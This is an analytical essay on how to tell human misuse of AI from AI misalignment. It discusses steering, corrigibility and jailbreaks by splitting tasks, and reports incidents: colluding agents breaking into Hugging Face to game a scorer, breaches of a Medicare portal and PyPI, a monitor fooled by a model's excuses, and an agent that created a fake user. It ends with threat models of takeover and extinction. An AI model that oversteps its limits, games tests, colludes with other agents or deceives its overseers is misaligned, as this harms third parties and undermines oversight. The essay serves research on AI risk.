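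Developers can also steer a model's internal representations, the patterns of activity that stand for ideas such as honesty or power. For instance, they can make a model more honest by finding the pattern for honesty and adding it while the model runs. The same technique can make a model less honest or more inclined to seek power. It requires access to the inside of the model, so ordinary customers can't use it, but developers, thieves who have the weights, and anyone who downloads an open-weight model can.

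Robustness research, which aims to keep a model's behaviour stable under unusual inputs, including jailbreaks, looks more promising. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung see no equally direct way for it to help people misuse AI, because it stabilises a model's existing behaviour without giving anyone a new way to change it. But a perfectly robust AI would be hard to redirect if its developers had chosen its goals badly.

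Many safety researchers want AI to be corrigible, meaning that people can still correct it after they have built it, because the first attempt may well go wrong. This is a sensible precaution against misalignment, but anyone who gains control of a corrigible AI can redirect it towards their own goals.

A more autonomous AI might protect itself against such people. An AI far cleverer than any human should usually succeed in resisting misuse if it is firmly committed to that goal. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung therefore suggest that limiting autonomy also involves a tradeoff, since it makes a misaligned AI safer but an aligned one easier to misuse.

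This protection works only if developers instil the goal thoroughly. They might teach an AI to carry out complicated instructions but fail to teach it to resist bad ones, which would be ideal for someone who wants to misuse it. Customers may also not want an assistant that resists them. For systems short of AGI, more autonomy probably makes misuse worse, since an agent gives attackers more openings than a chatbot and can do more damage once it is working for them.

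The experiments by Kutasov and colleagues complicate this account, because training a model to deal with users who might do wrong also improved the model's own conduct. But a malicious developer could presumably adapt this training by replacing its stories about admirable AI systems with stories about loyal henchmen.

This might not give him what he wanted, since emergent misalignment might turn the model against him too. Such side effects may protect everyone else a little for now. Better alignment methods might help him remove these side effects, which is the sort of tradeoff Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung have in mind.

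### How large the increase would have to be

Even a real tradeoff can be worth making. Let *m* be the chance of catastrophic misalignment, and let *u* be the chance of catastrophic misuse if the AI is aligned. The total risk is then

*m* + (1 − *m*) × *u*.

Suppose a research project cuts *m* from 0.3 to 0.1. The table shows the result for different effects on misuse. All the figures are invented for illustration.

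| Situation | *m* | *u* | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the project | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.37 |
| After it, with misuse no easier | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.19 |
| After it, at the break-even point | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.37 |
| After it, with misuse much easier | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.46 |

The project nearly halves the total risk if it has no effect on *u*, leaves it unchanged if it raises *u* to 0.3, and increases it if it raises *u* to 0.4. In this example, the project could double the chance that someone misuses an aligned AI and still reduce the total risk.

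Misuse catastrophes become more likely even if *u* stays at 0.1. Their overall chance rises from 7 percent (0.7 × 0.1) to 9 percent (0.9 × 0.1) because people are more likely to be able to control the AI. The total risk still falls by 18 percentage points, but someone who looked only at misuse would think the project had backfired.

A high risk of misuse also makes alignment less valuable, as YonatanK argues. If *u* stayed at 0.8, cutting *m* from 0.3 to 0.1 would lower the total risk only from 0.86 to 0.82.

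The formula gives both catastrophes equal weight and ignores the possibility of an AI that is aligned just enough to do one terrible thing, but it makes clear what a critic of alignment has to show. Yum argues that language agents would probably do more harm than good, and supports this with a list of good and bad things that well-aligned AI could bring, from better cancer diagnosis to bioweapons. Kirk-Giannini, in *Is Alignment Unsafe?*, replies that this is the wrong comparison. Better diagnosis and wider surveillance will probably come from advances in AI whether or not anyone solves alignment, so they shouldn't count for or against it. The list also leaves out a misalignment catastrophe, which alignment is supposed to prevent.

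Yum comes closest to answering this objection by pointing out that misaligned AI often does nothing worse than write a nonsensical Christmas carol or mistranslate a name, whereas malicious people who succeed in aligning an AI reliably get something harmful. But as Kirk-Giannini says, people who fear misalignment are thinking of capable agents that competently pursue the wrong aim. Agents that hack into companies without being asked are already a more serious problem than Yum's examples.

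Kirk-Giannini, who helped to propose language agents, makes the stronger argument in this exchange. But the reply doesn't prove that alignment lowers the total risk, because that would require estimating how much alignment work raises *u*, which neither of them does.

### Whether developers can escape the tradeoff

Aligning AI with everyone would be the most direct way to avoid this tradeoff, but whoever controls the weights can use the same methods to realign the AI with themselves. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung also point out that companies earn more from AI that serves its users, and that both companies and governments have reasons to favour their own interests.

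Friederich proposes a more radical version, in which AI systems belong to society across generations and take orders from no particular operator. They would be something like universities, whose norms of academic freedom help them resist governments that want convenient results. The systems would respect human rights and fend off anyone who tried to take them over. In return, people would accommodate some of the systems' preferences, perhaps about whether humans should crowd into big cities.

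An AI that no operator can command is also hard for any operator to correct. If its designers got its values slightly wrong, it would resist the people trying to repair it as effectively as it resists tyrants. Friederich recognises that such preferences could be catastrophic. In the formula, the proposal lowers *u* but risks raising *m*. The proposal would also be hard to introduce late, because the owners of an obedient AI would have to give up the power it had brought them.

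Training AI to refuse harmful requests often removes the tradeoff between preventing misalignment and preventing misuse. Guest and colleagues define alignment as doing what the developer intends. If the developer doesn't want its chatbot to help build bioweapons, a better-aligned chatbot will refuse more reliably, and customers will be less likely to misuse it.

The reply fails when the developer itself wants to do harm, a situation Guest and colleagues call the bad principal problem. It also fails when someone who has the model's weights retrains it, which in 2023 took only consumer-grade computers and a few hundred dollars.

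Customers who don't have a model's weights can still try jailbreaks. Yum mentions a journalist who couldn't get ChatGPT to write a phishing email, then easily got it to write a convincing technical-support message urging her editor to install an update. Such tricks have since become harder, but not impossible, to find.

Refusals may work better when users also risk being exposed. In *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, Boaz Barak imagines a North Korean intelligence officer considering using an American model for something illegal. He may as well try if the worst that can happen is a refusal, but he may not dare if the company might detect the attempt and expose the whole plan. The risk of exposure should deter spies with plans to protect more than it deters someone who expects to die in the attack.

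The remaining way to avoid this trade-off is to keep aligned AI away from malicious people. Guest and colleagues suggest licences for developers of powerful AI, controls on access to very large computing clusters, and better security for model weights. Yum doubts this would work for long, because hackers steal software, dishonest people pretend to be responsible until they have what they want, and responsible people can be corrupted or fooled. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung add that a government could force a company's staff to change the model.

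Restricting access to AI also leaves more power with those who keep it. Barak describes this as a conflict between control and distribution, because limiting the best models to a few trusted parties is a natural response to terrorism but a bad response to the concentration of power. Laws could reserve the most dangerous abilities for elected leaders and limit how they used them, but an AI aligned with a leader would do nothing to stop that leader from breaking those laws. Friederich compares such an AI to an army that puts the leader's wishes above the law. Strict access controls are therefore most useful against misuse by small groups, and could even make an AI-enabled coup easier.

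### Good character and oversight

An AI of good character might refuse to help a tyrant, even one who ran the company that made it. Anthropic's constitution for Claude has a section on avoiding problematic concentrations of power. Barak, writing in July 2026, shares this aim but thinks relying on a model's character to stop power grabs is bound to fail.

Part of the objection is about how much independence this would require of an AI. To stop a power grab, it might have to leak secrets or defy a government. Barak believes Edward Snowden's leaks were good for civil liberties in the United States, but he still wouldn't want an "AI Snowden". He thinks an AI shouldn't decide whether to reveal classified information, and that it would be undemocratic for a company to design one that did.

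An AI may also know too little to recognise what is going on. An official who receives a strange order can read the news and talk to a neighbour, but an AI in a classified facility may see very little beyond its task. If it were asked to compile the addresses of two hundred people, it might be unable to tell whether they were suspected spies or troublesome journalists. Armed forces also need systems that follow clear rules in wartime, so Barak expects strong pressure to give them models that refuse less. The people best placed to seize power would then have an AI that is less likely to refuse to help them.

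The worry about AI independence is a stronger objection to an AI leaking information than to it refusing a task. An AI can decline to help arrest a judge without telling anyone else, and a rule against arresting judges can be as clear as any other. The AI's lack of knowledge is a harder problem, because a plotter can divide a coup into tasks that each look routine.

Barak would rely on oversight, much of it done by AI monitors. People can erase a monitor's memory, so they could let it read far more secret material than they would show a human inspector. Officials also couldn't hide wrongdoing from a monitor by burying the evidence in thousands of pages. The press, ordinary citizens and the bodies that oversee the government would all need strong AI of their own, and the democratic process would decide how the government may use AI.

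This plan depends on alignment too, because the monitors have to serve the overseers. Barak thinks current models may misread their instructions or follow them in the wrong way, but don't secretly pursue long-term goals of their own, so a monitor won't conspire with the AI it is watching. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks reported covert cooperation among OpenAI's agents, which makes that harder to assume. A leader planning a coup also has a strong reason to keep the monitors out. Relying on the AI's character has a similar weakness, since the leader could order a more obliging model, but outside monitors might notice the replacement.

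### Choosing what to build

Whether humans or AI systems cause a catastrophe matters when a safety measure reduces one danger and increases the other, because the measure's overall effect then depends on how large each danger is. Some measures seem to reduce both, including efforts to slow the race between developers. If every measure did, people could treat the two dangers as one.

Suppose a company can build either an AI that always accepts correction or one with fixed principles that nobody can change. Using invented numbers again, let the correctable AI have an *m* of 0.05 and a *u* of 0.3, and the fixed one an *m* of 0.2 and a *u* of 0.1. The total risk is about 34 percent for the correctable AI and 28 percent for the fixed one, so the company should build the fixed one. If better security then halves the chance that anyone misuses the correctable AI, its total risk falls to about 19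 percent and the company should build that instead. So even if the company regards all catastrophes as equally bad, it needs to know how likely thieves and tyrants are to misuse its AI.

Fear of misuse can also increase the danger of misalignment. According to *The cruel trade-off between AI misuse and AI x-risk concerns*, a laboratory that considers itself responsible and mainly fears misuse has a reason to race towards a powerful defensive AGI while releasing as little as possible. People who fear accidents and think alignment is hard see racing as one of the worst things a laboratory could do. Both groups may have good intentions and differ only in where they expect a catastrophe to come from.

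Ngo's proposal to set aside the question of who is in charge works less well for alignment research than for the engineer with an intruder on her network. If a researcher publishes a better way to steer a model's goals, it would help developers who are losing control of their systems, but also criminals who have downloaded one. Guest and colleagues suggest sharing some such findings only with groups that work on reducing risks. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung want technical alignment papers to briefly assess how people might misuse the method, and want safety tests to cover misuse by designers and thieves as well as by ordinary users.

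They also call for research into methods that make an AI takeover less likely without giving anyone precise control over what the AI does. Besides robustness, they suggest AI control, which means restricting and monitoring the AI, as in DeepMind's second line of defence. This should give less power to someone misusing AI than a method for setting an AI's goals would. But a dictator with an unreliable AI could use the same restrictions to keep it working for him.

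## What the AI incidents of 2025 and 2026 show about the distinction

Most of the cases discussed so far have been hypothetical, but enough real incidents have occurred since 2025 to test the labels. None came close to causing mass death. The damage was to computer systems and private data, and one incident caused a large financial loss. For each incident we can ask who wanted the harm, what people had told the AI, what the AI knew, and what would have stopped it.

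### Two attacks that people ordered

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how hackers used Claude to spy on about thirty organisations. Anthropic believes the Chinese state backed them. Claude did most of the work, and the hackers stepped in only to make a few important decisions. Claude's training should have made it refuse, but the hackers split the attack into harmless-looking tasks and told Claude it was helping a security firm test its clients' defences.

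Anthropic was clearly right to classify this as misuse, since people used an AI system to get secrets they wanted. Claude's part looks more like a mistake, at least if it believed the story. A locksmith who lets a burglar into a house because the man claims to have lost his keys is careless, but he isn't a burglar. Anthropic could have stopped the campaign by catching the hackers sooner, or by building a model that required better evidence that its targets had agreed to the test.

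Outsiders have little way of checking this account. A security practitioner complained on the site mbgsec (2025) that Anthropic had published no technical data that would let others investigate. The practitioner also asked why Chinese spies who wanted secrecy would use an American company's model when they had plenty of Chinese ones. That is a reasonable question about who the hackers were, but the incident would be misuse whichever country they worked for.

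In the second case, thieves took about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in October 2026. Constantin (2026) reports in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* that the thieves spent five months getting into employees' computers. In June an engineer downloaded a developer tool they had tampered with. Binance noticed and replaced his computer, but by then the thieves had learned what he did and who his colleagues were. In September they contacted another engineer, who was looking for a new job, and interviewed him several times for a post at a company that didn't exist. He then downloaded a coding test that contained malware.

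On 20 October the hackers used his computer and one of Binance's own AI tools to take over the systems of two more developers. Nine days later they started emptying the exchange's wallets. Greig (2026), in *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft*, reported that the FBI and the US Secret Service blamed a North Korean hacking group. North Korea denies it.

This was also misuse, but that label overstates the AI's role, and "ordinary theft" would be about as accurate. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, the security executive Ori Segal argued that only the hijacked tool was new and that the other steps needed no AI. Binance might have prevented the theft by stopping staff from running strangers' code on work computers, or by limiting what the AI tool could access. A better-aligned tool might not have helped, because it could have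 mistaken the hackers for the engineer whose computer they were using.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. Each agent had to break into a practice program through a particular weakness and bring back a "flag", a piece of data proving that it had got in. Some exercises turned out to be impossible, and agents assigned one began looking for ways to cheat. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but the agents found they could leave each other messages in a shared store of software.

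Two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, investigated at OpenAI's offices. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used this message board and posted more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents later attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

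The agents carried out the attack for a petty reason, which was to avoid failing their exercises. Within hours of setting up the board, they had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any exercise. But they believed that an automated scorer would read the record of their actions and fail anyone who had obtained the flag improperly. They hoped that Hugging Face held records of other test runs that would show them how the scorer worked. OpenAI had never set up such a check, so the agents could have just handed in their flags.

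Nobody at OpenAI wanted the attack. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents recognised it as unethical and outside their assigned tasks, but joined because they thought the board's research into cheating would be useful and because they were generally inclined to help their peers. More than 90 percent of the 533 agents active on the board at that stage quickly took part. At least one refused on the grounds that the activity was malicious.

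The agents knowingly did harm that their developer hadn't intended, so misalignment is a good label. OpenAI seems to accept the label. At its request, the investigators considered whether the design of ExploitGym had contributed to the "misaligned behavior".

The best alternative explanation for the break-in is negligent testing. In *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, an article for the security company Sophos, McKerchar called the break-in more a failure of containment than a story about an attacker. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI hadn't known its agents were attacking Hugging Face. California has sued OpenAI, alleging that its safeguards were inadequate. In the LessWrong discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, one commenter noted that about 30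 to 40 percent of ExploitGym's target programs were impossible to break into as intended, and argued that impossible tasks are well known to make AI agents cheat.

Both labels fit, because they explain different things. Poor testing gave the agents a reason to cheat and a way out of their test environments. It doesn't explain why so many of them continued after recognising that the attack was wrong, which was a fault in the agents themselves. Either better isolation or agents that respected the limits of their task would have prevented the break-in.

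The investigation also had limits. OpenAI chose the period it covered and could remove confidential information from the report. The investigators had six days on site and could not run new tests on the main model, which OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes as an internal prototype not intended for release. Their remit didn't cover how the behaviour arose in training or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. We therefore know a lot about what these agents did and the reasons they wrote down, but much less about what they are like in general.

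### The Medicare portal

The ExploitGym agents were supposed to be hacking something, but another OpenAI agent had broken into an Australian government website three weeks earlier, on 18 June, during what Health Tech World's *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (2026) describes as a health research task. The site publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The agent accessed both public and non-public files, according to *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026).

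The agent got into the government server because the server carried out instructions that anyone sent through a public reporting page, without requiring a password. The breach was misalignment if the agent knew it wasn't authorized to give the server instructions, and a mistake if it took the lack of a password to mean that anyone was allowed to. "An assigned task pursued too far" is easier to defend than either label, but only because it leaves open what the agent knew.

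Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) reports that OpenAI discovered the breach in mid-August, while reviewing older activity because of the Hugging Face attack, and told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the breach. OpenAI has since said that it should have shared its early findings sooner. That statement is about the company's conduct and doesn't settle how to classify the agent's. Either a secure server or an agent that asked before using access nobody had offered it would have prevented the breach.

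### Claude in a supposed simulation

After the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic searched its own records and found four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during tests. An outside company had built all the tests. Each gave Claude a fictional scenario and a flag to find. The instructions said that Claude had no internet access, but a configuration error had given it access. None of the instructions said which systems Claude was allowed to attack.

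When Anthropic reported the first three incidents in July 2026, it described them as closer to operational failures than to misalignment. Claude had kept writing that it was in a simulation, so it seemed to have attacked real targets by mistake. Anthropic changed its mind in September and called Claude's behaviour misaligned in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. It said it had been wrong to make such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on Claude's own statements.

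The worst incident involved Claude Mythos 5, which decided to upload a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository that most Python software comes from. It needed an email account to register, and it looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number. It eventually published the package, which fifteen outside systems installed. Anthropic thinks they all belonged to security companies that routinely check new software. One of the systems leaked its login details, and Claude used them to enter the company's live database.

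To find out whether this was an honest mistake, Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model the evidence from the incident one piece at a time. The copies judged 79 percent of the pieces to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly made that judgment at only 1 percent of its steps.

Anthropic then reran the moment when Mythos 5 committed to the upload, adding clearer signs that the internet was real. The model acknowledged that the target might be real in about 88 percent of runs, up from about 11 percent, but it still went ahead in about 45 percent, much the same as before. Only an explicit statement that the machine was on the public internet reliably stopped it from uploading the package by its original route.

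This suggests that we can distinguish a mistake from misalignment by asking whether correcting the AI's belief would have changed what it did. For Mythos 5 the answer was mostly no, so a false belief can't be the whole explanation. Misalignment is the better label, although the model did respond once the evidence was indisputable. Google DeepMind's broad definition of "knowingly" would make the classification even easier, because the bias was in the model's own reasoning.

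During an exercise, Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company with the same name as the fictional one in the exercise. It realised that the company was real but assumed that the exercise included it, then downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model attacked much less often. Anthropic calls the behaviour reckless because the model hardly questioned its assumption, but in this case "mistake" is about as defensible a label as "misalignment".

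An unreleased research model seemed to behave best, but its restraint may have been luck. The machine it was supposed to attack shut down automatically after 24 hours, and the model went looking for it. It tested at length whether the internet was real, wrongly decided that it was a replica, and broke into neighbouring systems. It stopped when it recognised a real company's name, but when Anthropic replayed events from that point, the model stopped within ten steps only 5.5 percent of the time.

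In another rerun, Anthropic told the research model that it could end the exercise without penalty if the environment had failed. The model then gave up every time, soon after its target disappeared. The fourth incident, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, also happened after the model had been unable to abandon its task. There is a strong case for calling both incidents negligent testing instead, since a way to quit might well have prevented them.

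Anthropic also believes that none of the four incidents would have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. But the configuration error isn't a full explanation. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online after the testers had deliberately given it internet access.

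In both these incidents and the espionage campaign, people gave Claude a false account of its situation, and it attacked real organisations. The spies were lying and the testers were mistaken, but the model had much the same job to do either way. This supports Ngo's view that misuse and misalignment can look alike after the first step. A model that insisted on checking whether its targets had agreed to be tested might have prevented harm in both cases. Screening customers might have caught the spies but would not have prevented the harm from Anthropic's own tests.

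### Do failures stay tied to the task?

In July 2026 Boaz Barak argued in *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* that current AI models show only "bounded misalignment", meaning that even when a model misbehaves, the misbehavior stays tied to its task. He acknowledged that this could change as models become more capable.

The companies' later disclosures mostly support him. Anthropic found no sign in its four incidents that Claude had goals beyond the exercise. The agent in the Medicare portal was apparently still doing health research. Even the agents that attacked Hugging Face were only trying to get a passing score.

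But staying tied to a task only weakly limits the harm an agent does. While trying to get a flag, Mythos 5 sought an email account, then a phone number to get the account, and then cryptocurrency to get the phone number. Bostrom's imaginary paperclip maker never departs from its assigned task either. Barak acknowledges that bounded misalignment could be extremely harmful when the stakes are high.

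Based on its findings, Anthropic thinks Claude is unlikely to behave like this in ordinary use, when nobody has told it to carry out a cyberattack. The Medicare breach gives some reason for doubt, since that agent had been assigned health research, though it was a different company's agent.

The Hugging Face agents are also some evidence against the claim that failures stay tied to the task. According to Wijk and colleagues, some agents risked failing their own exercises to gather information for the group. For instance, an agent might volunteer to crash its own practice program to see whether an easier version would load in its place. Other agents looked for candidates with little computing budget left and pressed them to take part. An agent that sacrifices its own task to help others cheat on theirs is doing more than pursuing its task too eagerly.

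Barak could reply that many of these agents had little to lose, because their exercises were impossible or they thought the scorer would disqualify them anyway, and that the group was still trying to pass the test OpenAI had set. This is a fair defence, but it requires "the assigned task" to include a joint project that nobody assigned.

The more important question is whether AI systems can be trusted to watch each other. Barak's plan for oversight assumes that a monitor won't conspire with the model it is watching. The Hugging Face agents cooperated even though they had many different exercises. This is only indirect evidence against that assumption, because the agents weren't monitors and were all trying to fool the same scorer.

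The investigation itself provides closer evidence. Wijk and colleagues relied heavily on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models to read more than a thousand very long transcripts. The LessWrong discussion highlighted a footnote about an agent that had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under an innocent-sounding description. The AI analyst failed to say clearly that this was malicious and deceptive. A second AI analyst reviewed the case and suggested that the first might have made it sound too worrying, since the agent had obtained approval from the other agents on the board. The investigators had no specific evidence that either analyst had intentionally played it down.

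Anthropic had a similar problem when it tested whether its monitors would have caught the Claude incidents. One type of monitor, which read the models' reasoning, missed Mythos 5's behaviour because it accepted the model's conclusion that the internet was simulated and nobody was being harmed. The monitor and the model hadn't colluded, so Barak's claim still holds, but a monitor that believes every excuse isn't much more useful than one that colludes. It is easier to retrain, as Barak would expect, and Anthropic's newer monitors, which can block actions as they happen, caught this behaviour reliably.

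### Telling the source from the damage

The table puts the same four questions to six of the incidents.

| Incident | Who wanted the harm? | What had people told the AI? | What did the AI know? | What might have stopped it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage with Claude | The hackers | That it was testing clients' defences | Possibly no more than that | Catching the hackers, or a model that checked their story |
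| Binance theft | The thieves | Unclear | Unclear | Stricter rules for work computers and the AI tool |
| Hugging Face break-in | Nobody | To break into a practice program | That the attack was outside its task | Isolation, possible exercises, or agents that respected limits |
| Medicare breach | Nobody | To do health research | Unclear | A secure server, or an agent that asked first |
| Mythos 5 and PyPI | Nobody | That it had no internet access | It had strong evidence that the internet was real | Isolation, or an explicit warning |
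| Opus 4.7 and the real company | Nobody | That it had no internet access | That the company was real, but not that it was off limits | Isolation, or a list of permitted targets |

Misuse was easy to identify once investigators knew who had given the orders. Misalignment was much harder to distinguish from a mistake, because the difference depends on what the AI knew. Anthropic had complete records of Claude's actions and written reasoning, and still changed its classification within two months. Several of the incidents should be classified as negligent testing as well as misalignment or mistake, because the first label describes what the people did and the other two describe what the AI did.

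Investigators would have learned much less from the damage alone. Much like the engineer at the electricity company, the victims couldn't tell whose goal the intruder was pursuing. What an intruder takes may be a clue. Someone was converting the stolen Binance money into other currencies, which suggests a person who hoped to spend it. But Mythos 5 also looked for cryptocurrency, so missing money no longer proves that the thief was human.

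Even when investigators know whose agents were responsible, they may not know why the agents did it. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, OpenAI first reported that its agents had broken in to steal solutions to the test, but Wijk and colleagues later concluded that the agents mainly wanted to understand the scorer. METR now wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the motives behind the most serious ones, ideally with independent researchers.

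PyPI could remove Claude's package within an hour, and Hugging Face could cut off its intruders on 13 July, without knowing any of this. But if Australian officials had found the Medicare intrusion on their own in June, they might reasonably have suspected a foreign intelligence service. OpenAI had the records that could have corrected them, but it didn't look at those records until August, and then it sent its warning to a public inbox that staff checked once a day.

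## Whether human misuse or misaligned AI could kill everyone

The AI incidents of 2025 and 2026 caused financial losses, data losses and some embarrassment. Extinction would be far worse, and even an attack that killed billions of people could fall well short of it. Killing would become harder as the attack continued, because the people easiest to reach would die first. The survivors would include islanders, submarine crews, people in remote villages, and anyone who had seen the danger coming and isolated themselves. To kill everyone, an attacker would have to reach all of them, probably without working airports or power stations.

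### RAND's attempt to describe an extinction

In 2025 the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, published a study of whether AI could kill everyone. Michael Vermeer, the physical scientist who led the study, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. He and two colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, and then tried to describe one. They asked only whether an AI could succeed in killing everyone, not whether it would try.

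They examined nuclear war, disease and climate change. Firing all of the world's roughly 12,000 nuclear warheads would probably leave survivors, because there are too few warheads to hit everyone or contaminate all the farmland. They considered engineered diseases a plausible extinction threat, but some communities would isolate themselves, and an AI would have to kill them another way. Ordinary global warming wouldn't make the whole planet uninhabitable. An AI might do so by secretly producing much stronger greenhouse gases, if it could keep this up on an industrial scale without anyone stopping it.

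Extinction is hard to cause. A disease that killed 99.99 percent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand survivors could eventually allow the species to recover. To leave fewer than 4,000, an attacker would have to kill all but about one person in every two million.

The team concluded that an AI would need four things to cause human extinction. It would need extinction as an objective, control of the physical systems that would do the killing, and the ability to persuade people to help and to hide its actions for long enough. It would also have to keep operating without human support, because it would still have survivors to kill after society had started to collapse.

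So the hypothesis wasn't quite right. Vermeer thinks it would be immensely difficult for AI to cause human extinction, but that the idea isn't absurd, and that somebody might build an AI with all four capabilities without meaning to. He still opposes halting AI development, because people would lose benefits they care about to avoid something very uncertain. He would rather cut nuclear arsenals, restrict the most potent greenhouse gases and watch more closely for pandemics.

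AI systems have already shown a limited ability to deceive people and hide what they have done. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports an example from Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training AI on human feedback. During a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, a Claude agent posted malicious code on a public software site, where a human maintainer got in its way. The agent hid the evidence and created a fake user to argue that its request was reasonable. Pressuring one maintainer falls far short of deceiving every government on Earth, but the agent did it without a human accomplice.

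The requirement that the AI should aim at extinction is more doubtful. Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, tell a story in which nearly everyone dies although nobody set out to kill them. Robots gain legal rights and come to outnumber people as workers, customers and voters. Farmland earns more under solar panels than under crops, and pollution that poisons people doesn't bother machines. Within a few years of the world giving up farming, most of the remaining people have died, many of them from starvation. (The robots do kill some violent protesters on purpose, so "unintentional" is a slightly generous label.)

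Like gradual disempowerment, this scenario leads to extinction only if nobody who could feed the last humans chooses to. But it is a route to extinction that RAND's list of requirements would rule out. Vermeer's statement that none of his scenarios could happen by accident is true of the three methods his team studied, but may not be true of others.

### Taking control first

The Existential Risk Observatory, which tries to inform the public about such dangers, objected in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* that RAND had given no reason why a superintelligence would limit itself to three methods people had already thought of. The objection is true but hard to act on, and readers on LessWrong asked for a concrete example of another method.

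The Observatory's better objection is that an AI could take over the world first and kill everyone later. Conquerors seldom kill everyone in a territory they want. In May 1940, the Netherlands surrendered after German bombing killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, roughly one for every 8,000 of the country's nine million inhabitants. An AI that took over the world in a similar way would no longer have to hurry or hide. If it wanted everyone dead, it could take centuries to kill them and make people do much of the work.

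One reader objected that this changed the question, since RAND had deliberately studied only methods capable of killing everyone. The complaint is fair, but the Observatory's question is more important. Isolation could protect an island community from a plague, but not from fifty years of rule by something that controlled every ship. Taking control first removes most of the difficulty that RAND identified.

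However, control makes extinction possible without making it likely. Whether people survive under a ruler they can't resist depends on what the ruler wants. Most Dutch people survived the German occupation, but the occupiers and their helpers murdered about three quarters of the country's Jews.

### Who would want everyone dead

A human who conquered the world would presumably want to keep living in it. He might kill almost everyone else, as YonatanK fears, but he would spare himself and probably his family and friends. Misuse would cause extinction only if somebody wanted to die along with everyone else or made a terrible mistake.

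Torres (2016), in *Who would destroy the world?*, found surprisingly little discussion of who would destroy the world if they had the means. Kallenborn and Ackerman (2023), in *Existential Terrorism*, have since looked for ideologies that might lead a group to try. Some groups want to destroy a world they see as corrupt so that a better one can replace it. Some extreme environmentalists think other species can flourish only if humanity disappears. A third possible motive, which no known group has explicitly adopted, is the belief that ending all human life would be the kindest way to end suffering.

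The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo was a group of the first sort. It sought chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, hoping to start an apocalyptic war, and in 1995 it killed thirteen people with nerve gas on the Tokyo subway.

Even people like these often want somebody to survive. Aum's leader expected to emerge from the war as a new Christ. RISE, a radical environmental group, wanted to repopulate the Earth with a few enlightened revolutionaries. *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists* lists four aims such people might have: killing a large part of humanity, destroying civilisation, starting a worldwide war, and causing extinction. Someone could achieve any of the first three while many people were still alive.

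Kallenborn and Ackerman consider it almost certain that a handful of the world's eight billion people would like to kill everyone else, but they are reassured by how difficult this would be to do alone. It would be much easier for a group, but all its members would have to share the wish, and few ideologies encourage it. They conclude that terrorists are extremely unlikely to cause extinction or a worldwide collapse of civilisation, at least in the near to medium term.

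AI agents weaken this argument, because a loner with a team of capable agents doesn't need fellow believers. A model could refuse to help, as an accomplice with a conscience might, unless someone has trained it not to.

States have far more power than terrorists and even less reason to want extinction. Critch and Tsimerman imagine rival countries that program their drone fleets to attack whenever an enemy crosses a certain line. Each counterattack crosses another line, and leaders who try to stop look weak, so the war continues until almost everyone is dead. They call this intentional, following the legal principle that someone who sets out to murder one person and kills a crowd has murdered the crowd. That may be the right way to assign blame, but leaders who want to survive have a strong reason to build in a way to stop the attacks, unlike someone who wants everyone dead.

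Like Bostrom's paperclip maker, a misaligned AI could kill everyone without wanting anyone dead, because it might only want resources or freedom from interference. Fear for their own lives deters most human plotters from ruining the planet. An AI might lose nothing by doing so, since it can't catch a disease and doesn't need crops or clean air.

An AI that only wanted people to leave it alone could disarm them and stop there, since a few thousand fishermen, for example, would hardly threaten it. An AI that wanted unlimited resources would be much more dangerous to the last survivors, because it might eventually take the land they lived on.

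For now, people also run the power stations and chip factories that every AI depends on. An AI that could plan ahead would see that killing those people would eventually shut it down too. This protection will weaken as robots improve.

### A million people and a million copies

Rare motives become more dangerous when more people have the means to act on them. Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey, meaning moderately harmful or mixed. Nobody has yet drawn a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. According to the hypothesis, if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world becomes much better at preventive policing or global governance. Bostrom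 leaves open whether this is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

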